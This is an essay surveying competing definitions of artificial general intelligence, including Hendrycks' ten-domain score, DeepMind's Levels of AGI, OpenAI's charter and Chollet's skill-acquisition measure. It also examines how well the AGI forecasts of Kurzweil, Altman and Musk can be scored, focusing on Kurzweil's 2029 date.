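# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the dates forecast by Kurzweil, Altman and Musk

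## The term AGI and what a forecast of it must contain

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an artificial intelligence that matches human abilities across a wide range of knowledge and skills. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. People who use the term disagree about which humans the machine must match, at which skills, and how reliably. Even so, they have been predicting its arrival for decades, and several of the largest technology companies now say they are building it.

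The predictions of 2026 are hard to reconcile. In August, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Time magazine that by the end of the year his company would have an internal system he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). Eight days after that article appeared, in the first week of September, OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). People at the same company had therefore described AGI first as some months off and then, arguably, as already present. Others, including many of the specialists who answer surveys on the question, still put it decades away.

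Forecasts of AGI differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology is moving, but a good part of the difference comes from how they define AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a physicist at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the term AGI in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and it was about war. He feared that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military economy that ran without human workers, would start an arms race in which each side had reason to strike first. He argued that people had always restrained such races because they get tired, make mistakes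 and resist being herded into senseless wars. Older tales of robot soldiers, he wrote, had lacked "a general replacement for the human brain".

Gubrud's definition follows from that worry. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can substitute for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. The systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can do the work.

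Hardly anyone in AI research seems to have noticed, and the term had to be invented again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and who later cofounded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". That is the story Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, tells, and he adds that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. (He dates the book to 2005; IBM, in its own history of the term, gives 2007.)

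They wanted a new term partly because some researchers felt that their colleagues were perfecting single tasks and forgetting the field's original aim. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the coinage this way in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). The original aim had also become disreputable. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in the 1990s passed for "a nutcase".

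The inventor Ray Kurzweil used an existing phrase, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting name for a program like Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the different claim that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Not everyone welcomed the replacement. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that "AGI" was in effect a pejorative. It divided researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those supposedly wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped the whole field. Her complaint also helps explain why AGI is hard to date, because the term began as a label for a research program, and people could use it that way without agreeing on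 what would count as achieving AGI. Goertzel himself conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

### Narrow AI, superintelligence and the singularity

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which shows something like intelligence in only one domain. IBM lists chess, medical diagnosis and driving among the tasks where narrow systems made progress while AGI remained out of reach. A machine's range and its level of skill can vary separately, so narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence can't be ranked on a single scale.

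A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, so it is superhuman but extremely narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything. Both examples come from Musser, who interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas thinks the "G" refers to range. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed that AGI was already here, because the language models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

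Most people take AGI to require roughly human skill as well as breadth, and definitions begin to diverge over the skill requirement. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Peter Voss, another early promoter of the term, described the group's idea as a machine that can learn any mental work a competent person can do, and do it reliably. Other researchers have since raised the standard from a competent person to the best expert in each field. OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard instead. The next section covers these thresholds and their tests.

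Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or all humans together, in nearly every field. The pioneers expected AGI to become superintelligence sooner or later, since they saw nothing special about the human level, but they treated the two as separate ideas. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. The article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, on the US Marine Corps University website, for example, describes "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains.

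Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would "probably" surpass people, because it would also work without rest, have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and exist in as many copies as a factory could make. This is a respectable argument for treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and it seems right about output. It is less clear that a million tireless copies of a competent engineer could outthink the best physicist, and forecasting a machine that can is a much bolder claim. Anything that outdoes the best experts at every task also outdoes the merely competent, so a person's probability for superintelligence by a given date can never exceed their probability for AGI by that date. Two people who both say "2029" may disagree widely if one means AGI and the other means superintelligence.

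The singularity, by contrast, is a turning point in history. The writer Vernor Vinge set out the idea in 1993. In Gubrud's summary, AI systems that reach the human level start to improve themselves, an explosion of intelligence follows, and progress becomes so fast that nobody living before it can foresee what comes after. Kurzweil uses the word for the point, around 2045, when machine intelligence merges with human intelligence and vastly multiplies it. In everyday use the word has become very loose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman said in July 2026 that the moment had arrived. In early December he placed it in the future, saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the event has no agreed measurable threshold, so neither statement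 can be shown to be wrong.

### Kurzweil, Altman and Musk

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built music synthesizers and early reading machines for the blind, and has worked at Google since 2012. He has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, currently forecasts that the company will have AGI internally by the end of 2026. *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Latent Space, took him to mean that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December.

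Elon Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped found OpenAI, and started a rival, xAI, in March 2023 to build AGI. He has repeatedly predicted that AI smarter than any human was one to three years away, so his forecast has no fixed year. Goldman records an earlier forecast of 2025 or 2026.

### What a forecast needs

Latent Space normally avoids talk of AGI dates because it is "so ill defined and unaccountable". To fix both problems, a forecast must contain an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true.

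Most public statements about AGI are vaguest about the event they predict. Fortune reported that in late 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". The year is clear, but calculators and the chess machines of the 1990s already did things that we cannot do, so the prediction, read literally, was true before he made it. He plainly meant something stronger but did not specify it.

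The date in a forecast can also be unclear. Gubrud wrote that AGI might come "within the first few decades of the 21st century", which doesn't give a specific end date. A forecast of "next year" does, but the deadline moves if someone repeats the phrase in a later year.

The probability matters because a year given without one can stand for quite different beliefs. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not arrived already. The first year is then the most likely single year, at 20%, against 16% for the second and 12.8% for the third. The chance that AGI has arrived at all rises from 20% after one year to 36% after two, 48.8% after three and 59% after four. Two people who both believe this could still give different forecasts. One who names the most likely year will say "within a year", while one who gives the median, the date by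 which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, will say "in the fourth year". The first could also repeat "within a year" every year for a decade, and be wrong each time, without changing their mind.

With a stated probability, the listener can also judge how much a miss should count. A forecaster who gives 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten, so a single miss proves little. Judging such a forecaster takes many forecasts and a scoring rule. A later section applies such a rule to past predictions about AI.

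A forecast of AGI needs resolution criteria because, even when the speaker has been as clear as possible, two honest people could still disagree about what happened. Altman described this problem in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, saying that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that he and his interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" of its arrival. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when reporters at the Astra launch asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If that is what AGI is, no observation could show that a forecast of it had failed.

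Consider, then, the sentence "AGI probably by the end of next year", and suppose that someone says it in December 2026. One version that a stranger could score would be this:

> There is a 70% chance that by December 31, 2027, an AI system will exist that can match the median practitioner in at least 90 of 100 listed desk jobs, under blind grading of a week's ordinary work in each. Five examiners, named today and independent of every AI developer, will test any system they get access to, released or not, and will publish a verdict by June 30, 2028. If they have found no system that passes by then, the forecast counts as false.

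| Part | In the original | What the rewriting had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "AGI" | A human standard (the median practitioner), a range of work (100 desk jobs, so no plumbing or nursing), a pass mark, and a length of task |
| Date | "by the end of next year" | A calendar date that stays put when someone repeats the sentence |
| Probability | "probably" | A number, where the word allows anything above one half |
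| Resolution criteria | Nothing | Judges, a grading method, a rule for unreleased systems, a deadline for the verdict, and a default if the evidence is missing |

The original speaker might reject nearly all of these additions. Someone who meant the best expert in each field would consider the median practitioner far too easy a standard and would want a lower probability or a later year. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to do manual work would object to the list of jobs. The 70% is also a guess, and only the speaker can say whether it is fair.

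The version of the default rule above can also be unfair to the forecaster, who would be marked wrong if a laboratory built the machine but kept it to itself. Cancelling the forecast whenever examiners are refused access would avoid that injustice, but it would also let a company that had predicted its own success avoid a bad score by refusing access. This problem arises with a forecast like Altman's, which is about a system inside his own company. OpenAI makes the prediction, holds the evidence and, unless it invites outsiders in, announces the result.

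## How AGI is defined and measured against human abilities

Definitions of AGI usually compare a machine with one of four human standards, which run roughly from least to most demanding: an average person, a well-educated adult, the best expert in each field, and humanity as a whole.

### The ladder of thresholds

People use the term AGI for several levels of ability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building the most capable systems, defines "weak" AGI as performing tasks at an average human level. It defines "partial" AGI as performing most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy, and "full" AGI as autonomously performing roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or better.

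*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard, which falls somewhere between the average person and the expert. It explicitly rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge of educated people.

The highest level can be defined in two ways. A machine could beat every individual at every task, or it could beat all of humanity working together. The second is harder, since no individual can build an airliner but a few thousand people with the right mix of skills can. Beyond that point, human ability can no longer serve as a measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore treats progress as a rise in a theoretical score named after Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. The score is a system's expected performance across all computable tasks, or roughly every task that someone could specify in a computer program. It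 gives a meaning to "more intelligent than any human", but it can't be used to check whether a system fits that description because nobody can administer the test.

A phrase like "all human knowledge and skills" sets a standard above the human level, because no person meets it. A machine that did would have to be a competent tax lawyer, radiologist, bridge engineer and Korean translator at once. If a person needs five years to become an ordinary practitioner in one field, a hundred fields would take five hundred years. Some human abilities may also interfere with each other. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that the rapid changes in young children's minds make them fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. She concludes that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Her example is about brains, and a machine might combine a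 fast learner with a separate planner. But she is right that people differ in their mix of abilities, so "human level" isn't a single point.

### A score out of a hundred

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 coauthors tried to quantify the educated-adult standard. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth.

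The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory grew out of a century of studies in which psychologists gave many people a range of tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. If people who are good at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle are usually good at other kinds, the method groups those puzzles together, and psychologists infer a shared ability. The theory has three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

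A standard version of CHC has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six as physical or sensory, including smell, touch and movement, and built their ten domains from the rest. They also regrouped some abilities, for example by splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval and combining reaction time with other kinds of mental speed.

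Each domain is worth 10 points, so the maximum score is 100, which means AGI. The points within a domain are divided among narrower abilities. A grader gives the system tasks for each ability, judges how well it did, and adds up the points. The published scores are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
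| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a limited set of flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
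| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick out the largest number quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5, for instance, scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning: 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples), 2 out of 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system must sort cards by an unstated rule, using only the feedback "right" or "wrong".

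The zero for memory storage is the most important score in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues gave neither model any credit for keeping new information from one session to the next, a deficit they compare to amnesia. A system with the same zero and full marks in the other nine domains would score 90%. It would seem nearly finished to someone who saw only the total, even though it would have to relearn a job every day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

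*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the warning further and recomputes the scores with averages that reward balance. One such average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Because GPT-5 has a zero for storage, its geometric mean is 0%, compared with an ordinary total of 57%. This seems too harsh, and a small change in grading can alter the result greatly. If GPT-5 had received one point out of ten for storage, its geometric mean would have risen to about 49%, while its ordinary total would have risen only to 58%. The ordinary total is thus barely affected by the weakest ability, while the geometric mean can depend almost entirely on how generously that ability is graded. Listing the ten scores separately avoids both problems but doesn't give a single figure to report.

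A straight-line projection from the two totals would be a poor forecast. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about two and a half years apart and differ by 30 points. At 12 points a year, the remaining 43 would take until early 2029, the year Kurzweil forecast for AGI. But 23 of those 43 points were in storage, retrieval and speed, the three domains where GPT-5 had gained nothing on GPT-4.

A third score would help to test the line, but as of August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They invite anyone to do the grading, and others can do it because the definition describes tasks instead of setting fixed questions. However, two graders may reach different totals.

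The standard is also higher than its name suggests. The paper defines 100% as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat. The paper also acknowledges that the equal weights are a choice. Its examples are all in English.

### Whether human tests work on machines

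Psychologists designed these tests for people, and a machine may pass one for a different reason. A person who repeats a long list of digits backward is relying on short-term memory, which holds very little, so the result gives some indication of how they will cope with a complicated conversation. A language model has the whole list in its input while it answers, so it may do well without the result indicating much about its other abilities. Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Scientific American about bar exams and other school-style tests, arguing that a machine with a certain score can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do.

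Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, frames the objection in terms of measurement theory. A century of work on human tests has made the procedure reproducible, so two examiners will get similar results. It hasn't established that the adapted tests measure the same property in a machine, or that a score means the same thing for two machines with different designs. Some psychologists doubt the tests even when they are used on people. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison regards IQ tests as snapshots of what a culture values, and points out that today's high schoolers are no more intelligent than people a few hundred years ago, yet they learn calculus that was beyond almost everyone then. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate over AGI has made little reference to the literature on human testing.

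Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing narrow abilities one at a time, because on a broad task a system can use a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an entire project at the start of each session, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and want the tests to expose them. They also tell graders to reword questions, so that a company gains less by training its model on the published ones. Many researchers hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. On that view, it doesn't matter whether a machine reverses a list the way a human would.

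This answers the worry about cheating better than the worry about meaning. Testers use reversed lists only as samples of a wider ability, and inferring that ability from the sample relies on how abilities correlate in humans. The tests are probably more trustworthy when a machine fails. A system that can't recall yesterday's conversation lacks something that nearly every adult has, whatever the digit test measures. Passing every test would be weaker evidence that nothing else was missing.

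### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Two years before the ten-domain score, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind argued against setting a single threshold for AGI. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, they sort systems on a grid by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard.

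| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | People hired online for small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | An unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
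| 4: Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (superintelligence) |

(The authors first called level 4 "Virtuoso" and changed the name in a later revision.)

Morris and colleagues use the grid to compare other definitions of AGI. They assign level 1 to the claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI had already arrived in 2023. They think level 2 best fits many older definitions, and they match OpenAI's definition to level 4. Because these definitions span three levels, two people could agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

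From level 2 up, Morris and colleagues compare an AI system with adults who already have the skill being tested. For English writing, their example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. For reading X-rays, it would presumably mean people trained to read them. A Competent AGI (level 2) has to reach the median of such groups on most cognitive tasks. No single person could meet that standard if the list of tasks includes many specialist ones, though plenty of people could if it contains only everyday tasks. Morris and colleagues don't supply the list. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, and they leave open the exact figure and whether some tasks should be compulsory.

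The grid also has only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that it treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality. The distinction matters for the chatbots of 2023, which Morris and colleagues rated as Emerging AGI overall but also as Competent at a narrow set of tasks, such as short essays and simple programs. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* mentions only the second rating and reports that they denied the models any level of AGI.

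In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Levels of AGI as a first step and adds a method of measurement, which the grid lacked. It divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own knowledge) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

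To test a system, examiners first give it many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developer has never seen and that an outside body has audited. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. They report the ten percentiles separately, without a total, because a total could hide a score of zero on one faculty.

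Burnell and colleagues say a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Few people are average or better at everything, so this standard is higher than the "average person" level it seems to describe. If the ten faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. In fact, people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven, and a machine that only just cleared the median on every faculty would still be more evenly capable than about nine people in ten.

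The framework has no results yet for any real system, only profiles of hypothetical ones, because many of the tests it needs don't exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they saw the largest gaps. Several of these abilities, including metacognition, also lack their own domain in the Hendrycks score.

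### Economic work and the ability to learn

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is appealing because the effect on work is a large part of why people outside the field care about AGI. Altman has often used the term more loosely.

However, every part of that definition is open to interpretation. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Outperform" could mean doing better work or doing the same work for less money, and "humans" could mean the typical worker in a job or the best one. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market price. They also point out that a machine could be capable of doing a job but never be given it, for legal or social reasons, so a measure based on actual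 employment could miss AGI for years. Measuring what a system could do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to set up the comparison for each job.

OpenAI built a test called GDPval from samples of real professional tasks. According to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes, the company published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. That result would have been the most obvious evidence of whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

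Earnings alone would be a simpler but worse measure of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea underlying all of these definitions, that intelligence depends on how much a system can already do. He argues that with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a program excellent at almost any one task, but the program may still be helpless at the next. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for.

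His measure depends on four things. Scope is the range of tasks considered. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it sees while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from anything in that experience. Roughly, his formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks in the scope. If two systems start with equally negligible knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is about a hundred times as intelligent by this measure.

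It is hard to measure everything a large language model was trained on, so in practice Chollet's idea is tested with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that ordinary people find easy and that a system can't solve from memory. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in the second version. Scores on the third version have since risen steeply, though Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

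*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Aguilera Briones raises a more practical objection, that the benchmark may measure a talent for one family of puzzles. Supporters answer that the puzzles are varied and that people find them easy, so a system that fails them must lack some real ability. This is a fair defense of using the test to find gaps in a system's abilities, but passing the test doesn't show that a system has no gaps. Chollet's approach shares this limitation with the tests borrowed from psychology.

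### Physical skills, reliability and who decides

| Definition | Can it be measured? | Do physical skills count? | Does reliability count? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-domain score | Yes, with some judgment by the grader | No | Very little | Anyone who runs the tests |
| Levels of AGI | Not until someone agrees on the tasks | Not required, but they add generality | As part of performance, with no set pass rate | Nobody so far |
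| OpenAI charter | In principle, job by job | Unclear | Implied by "highly autonomous" | OpenAI, by default |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, on ARC-AGI puzzles | No | Not separately | The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark |

Definitions of AGI used to include physical skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, often credited to the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, asks a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Definitions have since narrowed to what a person can do at a computer. Mitchell attributes this to robots' continued struggles with objects while computers got better at nearly everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues have a more principled reason for leaving out physical skills, since they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. Both accounts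 can be true, but a narrower definition also brings the forecast date forward, and a forecaster who relies on it shouldn't then imply that plumbers and nurses are about to be replaced. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous about physical work. Plumbing is economically valuable, but Morris and colleagues take the company's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a hint that it didn't mean to include such work.

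Reliability gets little attention. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a definition of AGI that requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He is also a coauthor of the ten-domain score, where the only explicit reward for reliability is 4 points out of 100 for not making up facts. A system that freely invented facts could therefore score 96% by passing every other test. GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points.

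Whether a system can do an ordinary work task can depend on the success rate required. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra can manage 12-hour tasks alone if the required success rate is 50%, but only 70-minute tasks if it is 80%. A definition that says "can do the task" without giving a percentage could fit either figure. Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how much a system's answers vary when they repeat a question.

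Declaring that AGI had arrived once had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Their agreement contained terms that would change once AGI arrived, but the companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed period, according to Huxiu. The change removes one motive for declaring AGI early or late, but it doesn't bring in an outside judge.

### Grading the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for comparing definitions, DAF-AGI, in a paper from June 2026. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

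- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results
- whether it says if the system must act on its own
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, who can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rules. There is no overall grade, because it could hide the fact that an interested party controls a technically good definition.

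OpenAI's charter rates partial on all five criteria. "Levels of AGI" rates higher on breadth and autonomy. The ten-domain score and Chollet's approach have the same ratings, high on three criteria and partial on autonomy and stability over time. But they measure different things, so even a careful choice by these criteria wouldn't settle whether a given machine is AGI.

Aguilera Briones then tests a popular argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument could hold only under a definition based on a chosen set of tasks. The systems did not qualify as AGI under the ten-domain score, Levels of AGI or Chollet's test, and the charter's definition could not be applied without data on how far machines could replace workers. The phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a standard that requires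 the whole range of abilities, but the argument applies it to only a selection of them. Newer models may well change some of these results, but using the phrase this way would be just as misleading for them.

The ratings are one person's judgment, and Aguilera Briones says that independent raters still need to test the procedure. The ratings also depend on the procedure's purpose, which is to settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Forecasters should weigh the criteria differently, as the paper acknowledges, and prefer a definition tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal standard. For forecasting, the ten-domain score has a clear advantage over the charter because it has a fixed scale and two past values. It would be far more useful if someone graded the models of 2026.

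## Kurzweil's forecast of 2029

Ray Kurzweil's forecast is older than all four definitions compared above. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Kurzweil gave the same year in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he recalls that many observers in 1999 thought no machine would ever pass.

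He hasn't changed the date since. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that AGI "will be here by 2029". In January 2026 he discussed Musk's date of 2026 on the Moonshots podcast. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as expecting "a lot of things that remind us of AGI" that year, but nothing convincing. He thought people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and that everyone would accept it by 2029.

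Kurzweil treats 2029 as a deadline rather than the most likely year. In June 2024, a radio host asked him whether a machine might pass the Turing test earlier, and he replied that it "probably will happen sooner than that" (Science Friday, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024). He must put the chance of success by 2029 above one half, but he didn't say how far above.

### What has to happen by 2029

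Kurzweil has described his 2029 forecast in several ways. The original forecast was about the Turing test. It can't have referred to "AGI" by name, because almost nobody used the term in 1999. In the 2024 radio interview, however, he recalled predicting "the Turing test and also AGI", and explained AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can do.

A week later, Kurzweil gave a more careful definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic, had written that Kurzweil was pushing AGI back to about 2032. Kurzweil emailed him a correction, which Marcus (2024) printed in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. In it, Kurzweil still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can" and still expected it by 2029. He said that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher standard that might take longer.

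Kurzweil's standard for AGI seemed to be higher by October 2024, when he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that whatever any human can do, the AI of 2029 will be "comparable to that and better than that". According to TeamDay, his definition in the 2026 interview required expertise across thousands of fields.

The June 2024 and October definitions are closer than they look if "an educated human" means any educated human, since that includes radiologists and tax lawyers. But only the October definition includes the best poets, so Kurzweil's forecast could be right by the June definition and wrong by the October one. It seems fairest to hold him to the later, more demanding definition.

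At times Kurzweil has treated passing the Turing test as equivalent to reaching human-level intelligence. In 2014, for example, he wrote that "with the right rules" it was the right way to assess such intelligence, as The Daily Dot reported. In his 2024 book, he separates the two. A program that instantly solved every math problem would be recognizable as a machine, so a machine has to hide its strengths to pass. By the time one can pass, he argues, it will far exceed the best humans in most fields.

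That is plausible if judges probe for whatever the machine still can't do. But a machine might chat convincingly for hours and still be unable to do a radiologist's job for a month. Another might fail the test despite doing thousands of jobs at expert level, because its developers trained it never to pose as a person.

### From cheap computing to a date

Kurzweil's forecast starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For instance, engineers use existing computers to design new chips.

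His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy on the best machines from 1939 to 2023. He told Science Friday that the figure rose from 0.000007 to 135 billion. (He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but those figures give about 19 quadrillion.) That is a doubling about every 19 months for 84 years. According to Kurzweil, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is a slightly faster rate of one doubling every 16 months.

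The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil regards it as part of a longer trend. Before transistors, engineers built computers from relays and then vacuum tubes, and he finds no break in the trend where one technology replaced another.

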